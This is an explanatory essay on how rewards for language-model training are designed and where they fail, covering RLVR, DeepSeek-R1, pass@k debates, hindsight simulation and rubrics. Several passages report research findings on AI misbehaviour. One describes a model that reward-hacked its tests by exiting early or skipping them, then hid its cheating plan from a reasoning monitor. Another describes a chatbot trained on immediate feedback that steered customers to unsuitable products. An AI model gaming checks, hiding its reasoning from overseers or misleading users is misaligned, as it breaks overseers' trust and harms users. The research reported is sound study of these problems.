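A model doesn't necessarily need to have seen a strategy before to reward it. If it can check each step of a proof, it could reward a proof that uses a new idea, just as a person who can multiply could have checked Karatsuba's multiplication method. In such cases, a reward from the model could teach the policy strategies that appear nowhere in its pretraining text. None of these experiments tested this, since they measured agreement with known answers, human preferences or another model's scores.

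Self-testing is promising for a different reason, because researchers have already studied it and the evidence is in the text that models learn from. The blog-post experiment suggests that training can bring out such knowledge when people's labels would hide it. But this is worth testing directly, with questions on which labellers reliably prefer the worse plan, to see whether the trained model recommends the better one.

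These methods help least when nobody can recognize a strategy's merit until someone tries it. For example, a language model trained on what people had written about Go before AlphaGo Zero might have found a coherent set of labels that favoured the standard corner moves over the variations AlphaGo Zero came to prefer through play.

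## Does rewarding checkable outcomes teach strategies that labellers would miss?

AlphaGo Zero came to choose variations that no professional had played, because they won games. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) similarly rewards language models for results, which a program checks after each attempt. Nobody rates the method, so labellers' blind spots about methods can't affect the reward. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new strategies, though a 2026 experiment found fairly clear cases. The program can only reward what it checks, which may be much less than what people want.

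### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The quick way is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Adding the numbers one at a time is slower.

The model writes eight solutions. Two use pairing and get 5,050. The other six add the numbers one at a time, and only one of them gets 5,050. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

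$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that solution. With three right answers out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The update makes every word of a right solution more likely and every word of a wrong one less likely, but limits how far the model can move in one step.

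Training pushes pairing up twice, for a total of 2.58. It pushes adding one at a time up once and down five times, for a total of −2.58. The model therefore shifts towards pairing, although the calculation doesn't depend on the method. A labeller who thought pairing looked like a trick would have had no influence on the result. But a solution that reached 5,050 through two mistakes that cancelled out would also have received an advantage of 1.29.

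Training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions are rare. If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens on the problems where the model most needs a new approach. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

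Automatic checks take little effort, so developers can partly make up for this with more attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on about 5.3 million solutions (512 per step for 10,400 steps). A strategy that appeared in one solution out of 10,000 would turn up about 530 times, compared with six or seven times in a set of 33,000 labelled pairs.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

Developers usually show a model worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped this step for R1-Zero. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored, and argued that a model trained to copy people can't do better than the examples it copies. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says more specifically that solutions written by people often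 leave out reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

Training rewarded R1-Zero only for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. Both final scores are far above the average human competitor's.

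R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer. The model began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated labelling, an AI judge tended to mark down this kind of backtracking. R1-Zero's training reinforced it because solutions that used it were right more often.

The model probably didn't invent these habits. DeepSeek reports that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The result shows that rewarding right answers can make careful checking much more common without anyone demonstrating it, but not that the checking was new.

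R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek involved people again when it built R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked them. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of these examples and then went back to reinforcement learning.

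| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on readable reasoning | After more RLVR | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Arena-Hard (an AI judge compares answers) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Fine-tuning on readable reasoning made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in mathematics to the small number of examples, so the drop isn't good evidence that a human style of reasoning is worse. R1 later recovered on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad. The team also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered its performance, but they kept the reward because people prefer text they can read.

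R1's final training stage added rewards based on preferences, but most of those preferences didn't come from people. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used its earlier model, V3, to judge 66,000 pairs of answers, four times each, with the order of the answers randomized. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so it could not penalize backtracking in the reasoning that came before.

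DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 during this stage. That score also came from an AI judge, so the rise is weak evidence that the answers became more useful to people.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding results

Rewarding only the result gives a model little information about where it went wrong. If a 20-step solution fails because of a slip at step 17, the update makes all 20 steps less likely. The alternative is to judge each step, which researchers call process supervision.

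Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding results with judging steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Rewarding results produced about as many right answers and needed less labelling. But getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Of the solutions by their best system that reached the right answer, 3.4% contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

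A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported stronger results for judging steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and trained a reward model on them. When this model selected the best of many attempts at each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment tested how well the reward models selected solutions, and did not train a policy on their scores.

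Step-by-step judging doesn't always bring labellers' limits back. Someone who can multiply can confirm every line of Karatsuba's method without seeing where it is going, so asking only whether each step is valid doesn't penalise an unfamiliar strategy. Asking whether each step is a good idea can. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step as neutral, instead of positive, if it was valid but a poor suggestion, so a strategy that seems pointless until its last few lines could lose marks on nearly every step. Some developers may want this limit, and a method called MONA deliberately rewards the steps that a person expects to work out well.

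A program can also score a step by having the model finish the solution from there eight times and counting how many attempts reach the right answer. If six do, the step scores 0.75, however odd it looks. This takes many more attempts, and even an excellent step will score badly if the model can't yet build on it.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, both those that judge steps and those that judge results. The team had seen models exploit such reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have been expensive.

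### Does RLVR only bring out what is already there?

A reward can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions that the starting model could already produce.

They tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

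$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A test might have two problems, one that the starting model solves in 5% of its attempts and another that it solves in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 3.5% to about 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, training lowers the average score from nearly 100% to about 61%. The trained model is far more useful, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem.

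Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

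The starting model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained model could solve. It also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. For comparison, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its starting model however many attempts both were given.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR is limited by what the model can already do, it can get past the limit that labellers impose, because what the model can already do could be far beyond what a typical labeller would recognize as good. For example, a model that recommends self-testing in 10% of its study plans already has the strategy. To recommend it more often, the model needs a reward that rises with students' test results, which labellers who prefer rereading can't supply.

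Some objections concern the measure. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting only attempts whose reasoning is also right, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning when measured this way. But luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes all the tests.

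*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a model can learn to solve problems it could almost never solve before by getting better at simple skills it already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 27,000 tries, so it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the problem on about 36% of single attempts.

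### Small changes with large effects

Newer experiments on small models give some support to both sides. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on school mathematics. Its accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model could already solve these problems before RLVR. The 94.5% starting figure fits that conclusion, but Yue and colleagues' results would suggest that the share should then fall, and it rose slightly. The problems may have been too easy for the experiment to be a good test.

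Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that made a trained model better than its starting model. They had the starting model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

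Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%. Imitating the trained model's use of "Wait" with a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, as well as many less visible choices of wording. Rewarding reasoning by its appearance is therefore risky, because a labeller who had noticed that good solutions often contain "Wait" might reward the word wherever it appeared.

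With 256 attempts, the starting model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the starting model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that training creates new lines of reasoning. But the mixture solved significantly more problems than the trained model, so a trained model's own results at 256 attempts may understate the value of what it learned.

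Other work suggests that the answer depends on the problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning matches different problems with different strategies from the pretraining data, and that this sometimes matters more than improving the strategies themselves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks, because ordinary RLVR mainly strengthens reliable solutions.

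Developers can add strategies from outside the model. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then resumed RLVR. They repeated this cycle three times, using worked solutions for only 20 problems per round. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. But the new strategies came from the teacher, so this method does not help a model learn a strategy that no teacher knows.

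### Strategies the starting model did not have

To show that a strategy is new, researchers need to know what the model learned before RLVR, and nobody can read all of a large model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by creating an artificial language and pretraining a small model only on that language.

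The language has rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. For example, "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a", so "bae" can be reduced to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only moves that applied one rule at a time. The researchers then gave the model long strings to reduce to a single target letter, with a limit on how much it could write. The harder strings were too long to reduce within that limit one rule at a time.

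The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although the training problems came only from the three easier levels.

The researchers could check every move, so they know how the model solved the problems. It first got better at applying single rules. Later it began to merge several rules into one valid move, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Since the shortcuts never appeared as moves in pretraining, they are stronger evidence of a new strategy than a pass@k curve.

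An invalid shortcut that led to the right letter would have earned the same reward, and a model trained with another method learned many such shortcuts. That method discarded failed attempts and trained the model to copy the successful ones in full, including any invalid moves. GRPO also trains on failed attempts. Suppose an invalid move appears in two of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones. Copying the successes teaches the model to use the move, whereas GRPO makes it less likely.

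Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. They taught it to simplify logic circuits one piece at a time, using made-up symbols so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew. At that stage, it rarely solved circuits that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts at each, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also used a shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

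These experiments show that RLVR can do more than select among complete solutions that the model already had. But the new strategies combined moves the model could already make, and the length limit encouraged those combinations. The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data, and they hardly developed when it contained as many letter-reducing moves but fewer of them in a row. Merging two rules is much simpler than finding a strategy that would surprise an expert, and nobody asked labellers whether they would have rejected these shortcuts.

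A strategy learned this way may not carry over to other problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model learned through RLVR to solve equations about strings of letters by working out the answer, but on unfamiliar kinds of equation it fell back on listing possibilities, with poor results. Training it on a related kind of problem at the same time restored the better strategy.

None of these studies tests the largest models, which start with many more skills to combine. Still, a developer who wants a model to learn new strategies has reason to include problems that range from easy to hard, so that the model can succeed at the easy ones and build on them.

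### A proof too long to read

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is right. A grader can compare a numerical answer with the known one, but has to check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. A program can do this if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. The communities that maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib,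 certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

No labeller could have judged that proof by reading it, let alone compared it with a rival. The program's result doesn't depend on whether the approach is familiar, elegant or understandable. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. They may eventually understand more of the argument, since a version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

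The proof shows that a reward can be accurate far beyond the point where human judgement fails, provided that the goal can be stated in a form that a program can check. It is not evidence about training, because Lean would have accepted the same proof from a model trained in any other way. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, by Alpöge's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

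### When the tests pass but the work is bad

Most goals are harder to state than a theorem. Software tests, for example, check a program's output only in the cases somebody thought to include. For R1's competition problems, DeepSeek had a language model write the tests. The team removed tests that correct programs failed, then chose ones that caught mistakes in programs known to be wrong. This method is sensible, but it is best at catching the kinds of mistake that people have already made.

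Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to comments as a human contributor would, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current models in ordinary use.

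Maintainers have blind spots too, and some may have rejected a good design because it was unfamiliar. But they also know things that the tests don't measure, such as whether the next person will be able to understand the code. Training only on the tests doesn't reward a model for writing code that people can understand. Adding the maintainers' opinions to the reward would, but it would also teach the model any prejudices they have.

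Models can also learn to pass tests without doing the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model found two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both earned the reward, so training reinforced them, just as it reinforced pairing numbers in the sum from 1 to 100.

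The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second AI model could spot it. When the researchers also penalized the model for such reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plan. Fixing the tests worked better, but someone has to notice the trick first.

A model can reach the right answer without cheating and still give a misleading explanation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding results alone doesn't ensure that the written reasoning leads clearly to the answer, or that the answer depends on it. Adding rewards for both qualities improved them without making the answers less accurate. Without such rewards, people may struggle to learn a new strategy from the model that found it, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that made it succeed.

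## What can be done when outcomes are slow, costly or a matter of opinion?

A program can check a sum immediately, but the results of most advice take time to appear, cost money to measure, or are a matter of opinion. Developers can wait for the real result, simulate it, or split the judgement into smaller questions that an AI model can answer immediately. Waiting is the slowest option, but it is the best way to reward a strategy whose merit nobody has recognized.

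### Judging a recipe and tasting the cake

Even a matter of taste can have an outcome. An expert might mark down a cake recipe because it includes mashed beetroot, but whoever eats the cake can still say whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton, who give this example, call the eater's report a grounded reward because it measures the recipe's result.

Dozens of other signals are possible, including exam results, heart rate, profit, energy consumption and likes. Few people would want an assistant that pursued just one of these. A fitness assistant rewarded only for a user's daily steps, for example, could push them to keep walking when they needed rest.

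Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network computes a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use their exam results. At the upper level, the user sometimes reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust which signals the network uses and how it combines them. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning from measurements.

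Suppose the reward is initially thousands of steps plus hours of sleep. A plan that leads to 12,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 17, and one that leads to 8,000 steps and eight hours scores 16. The user follows the first plan for a few weeks and reports feeling exhausted, so the network learns to count each hour of sleep twice. The plans now score 22 and 24, so the assistant switches to the second without the user having to judge either plan in advance.

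Silver and Sutton suggest the same kind of correction to address the worry that an agent might pursue a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, until it had used up the Earth's resources. Signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward before then, though they say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

Because the user's satisfaction is the final measure, labellers' limits could return at the upper level. A student who finds self-testing discouraging might report dissatisfaction before the exam, and the network might learn to give more weight to enjoyable study and less to exam results. Asking again after the exam would help, because the student would then know how the plan turned out.

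### Delay, cause and the choice of signals

The proposal leaves several practical problems open, the first of which is delay. A model can attempt the same sum eight times in a minute, but a student can take Friday's test only once, after following one plan. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials take time, and count this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI's self-improvement. The delay is only a drawback for anyone trying to train a study assistant.

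It is also hard to tell what caused a result. A student may pass because they already knew most of the words. Developers can average this out by randomly assigning different plans to many students and comparing the results, and a model that samples its answers already provides some of that randomness. If two plans had pass rates of 90% and 60%, 20 students per plan would usually be enough to show which is better. If the rates were 62% and 60%, it would take about 4,800 students per plan for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The problem is worse for a health assistant that gives advice every day for six months, because developers then have to judge about 180 pieces of advice by one change in resting heart rate.

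Someone also has to choose what to measure. If cramming on Thursday night produced the best scores on Friday but the student forgot the words by Christmas, a reward based on Friday's test would teach the assistant to recommend cramming. If a strategy's benefits show up only in something nobody measures, a grounded reward gives it no more credit than a labeller who overlooks them.

Silver is now working on learning from experience at Ineffable Intelligence, a company he founded in London after leaving Google DeepMind. Sovereign AI, a British government fund that invested in the company, describes its goal as a "super learner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and had since hired six senior people, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

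FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* says the company had released no paper, benchmark or demonstration by summer 2026. FutureSearch's median forecast for the first of these is February 2028, and it thinks the most likely subject is games or simulated environments. Success there would be weak evidence that the company's approach works when outcomes are slow, since the winner of a game is known as soon as it ends.

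### Showing the evaluator a simulated result

People who rate advice straight away are partly rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, and an adviser can make that prediction more favourable with false promises. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) to address this without waiting for the real outcome. A model simulates what happens after the advice, and the evaluator sees the simulated result before rating the advice.

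Their main experiment was about shopping. A chatbot knew the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and usually had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The experiment went like this:

1. The customer talked to the chatbots of two different shops and decided what, if anything, to buy from each.
2. In the RLHF version, the customer then said which shop's service was more satisfactory.
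3. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned whether the purchases met the requirement, and then chose between the shops.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on about 10,000 of these comparisons.

They measured how well the customer actually did with this formula:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

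In one of the paper's examples, television A has 8K resolution and costs $1,860, C also has 8K and costs $1,438, and B costs $1,010 but its resolution isn't specified. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

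The table shows averages for a Llama 2 chatbot with seven billion parameters. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used with a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

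With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Hindsight removed most of the harm, but the average utility of 0.18 was only slightly better than buying nothing.

These customers were all simulated, but Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people. They gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios and a chatbot trained either on immediate feedback or with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

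| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one was much more useful. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people did. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot. However, the study covered only ten scenarios, and participants chose from fixed questions and read answers the researchers had generated in advance.

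A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, acted as the customer and gave the feedback that trained the chatbots. To check whether it could stand in for people, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people and took the majority's choice of shop. The model agreed with the majority all ten times. This is reassuring, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it all ten times.

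### When the simulator has the same blind spot

Simulating the result was easy in the shopping experiment because a table listed every product's features. Predicting how well a student will do after a week of self-testing is much harder. If a simulator learned from the same advice as the labellers, it might predict pass rates of 50% for self-testing and 70% for rereading, instead of 90% and 60%.

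Suppose labellers see one simulated student for each plan and choose the plan whose student passes. If both students pass or both fail, they choose rereading 70% of the time, as they would without a simulation. With an accurate simulator, they would choose self-testing about 53% of the time, up from 30%. With the mistaken simulator, they would still choose it 30% of the time.

Labellers would find both simulators more persuasive if they saw the average of 1,000 simulated students. Nearly all of them might choose self-testing after seeing the accurate simulator's results, while the mistaken simulator might raise the share who prefer the worse plan from 70% to nearly 100%.

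Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors don't encourage deception, because the simulator can predict the outcome without seeing the conversation. A chatbot gains nothing by persuading the customer that a television has 8K resolution if the simulated customer will find out that it doesn't. The argument is sound, and it explains why the method reduced false promises. But a simulator that the conversation can't influence can still be wrong about a strategy. If it predicts too little benefit from self-testing, an honest description of the plan won't correct the error.

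The researchers tried a weaker simulator, using the chatbot's own small model in place of the large one. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This suggests that the method can tolerate some inaccuracy, at least when the question is whether a product has a certain feature. The test doesn't show what happens when the simulator is consistently wrong about which option is better.

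Sutton has a more general reason to distrust simulators. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page about an interview with him and Khurram Javed, their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so any approximation needs constant updating. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* does propose that agents predict the consequences of their actions, but they keep correcting those predictions as real results come in. Adding some real test scores to hindsight simulation could correct it in a similar way. Even a few dozen could reveal that a simulator had ranked rereading and self-testing in the wrong order.

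A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees $N$ steps into the future, leaving out the rest changes the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is at most about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A strategy that looks worse at first and better later therefore needs a long simulation, but predictions usually become less reliable further ahead. The bound covers only the missing steps, not mistakes in the steps the evaluator sees.

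An evaluator who sees an accurate result may still not know that another option was better. In one case that the paper presents as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A cost $950 and model B cost $770, and both had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, and would have learned afterwards that it had adjustable racks, but not that B would have saved $180. Likewise, a student who rereads the list and passes has no reason to complain, and never finds out how they would have done with self-testing. Rewards should therefore be based on comparing the results of different strategies, and not just on whether each person was content with the one they got. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator saw full information about all the options, but nobody has that information about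 a real student.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

When developers can neither wait for an outcome nor simulate it well, they can at least make the judgement more specific. A rubric is a list of criteria, like the marking scheme for an essay. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the results combine into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula

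$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake got 0.9.

A rubric for the Spanish study plan might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Rereading plan | Self-testing plan |
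|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole word list before Friday | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Spreads the work over several days | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Sounds encouraging | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending a sleepless night | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.90** |

All four criteria are sensible, and a judge could apply them correctly. The rereading plan still wins, because the self-testing plan includes a warning to the student that it will feel slow and discouraging.

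This small gap matters because Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group of answers. If four of eight answers recommend rereading and score 1.00, and the other four recommend self-testing and score 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. A model rewarded with an overall rating from an AI judge scored 23.9%. Comparing each answer with a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using rubrics written by an AI model that had seen the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

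Training and testing both used criteria, and GPT-4o mini, a small model, judged both, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. In a separate science experiment, rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, by up to 7% relative to overall ratings. This gain was much smaller, but it suggests that the method teaches more than how to score well with a judge.

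Rubrics can also be useful where a program already checks the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer passes the check.

### Merits that nobody listed

The study-plan rubric has no criterion for whether the student has to recall the words without looking. If the developers added one with a weight of 1, the rereading plan would score 0.74 and the self-testing plan 0.92. But they would have to know that recall matters before they could add it. A rubric drawn from a reference answer has the same weakness, because it may have no criterion for what makes another strategy better than the reference.

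Gunjal and colleagues saw a related problem when they used one generic list of criteria for every prompt. The list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. In their most successful method, the judge reads the criteria and then gives an overall score, so it could in principle give credit for a merit that isn't listed. But the judge would have to recognize that merit, and rubrics were supposed to reduce this reliance on the judge.

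Looking at real answers before writing the criteria helps only with merits and faults that appear in those answers. *DRACO* (2026) describes a fixed rubric made this way for AI agents. An untrained model attempted each of 90 tasks eight times, GPT-5.4 proposed criteria for each task, and the researchers reduced these to a single list of 21. The untrained model failed the criterion about protecting secret values in 81.8% of attempts and the one about using only permitted tools in 2.8%. If the model later learned a strategy that appeared in none of those 720 attempts, the list might have no criterion for its merits.

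A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves. *RARE* (2026) tracks the share of the original criteria on which all eight attempts at a prompt get full marks. That share grows throughout training, and those criteria can no longer distinguish a good answer from a better one. When training continued from the same point with either the old rubric or a revised one, the revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

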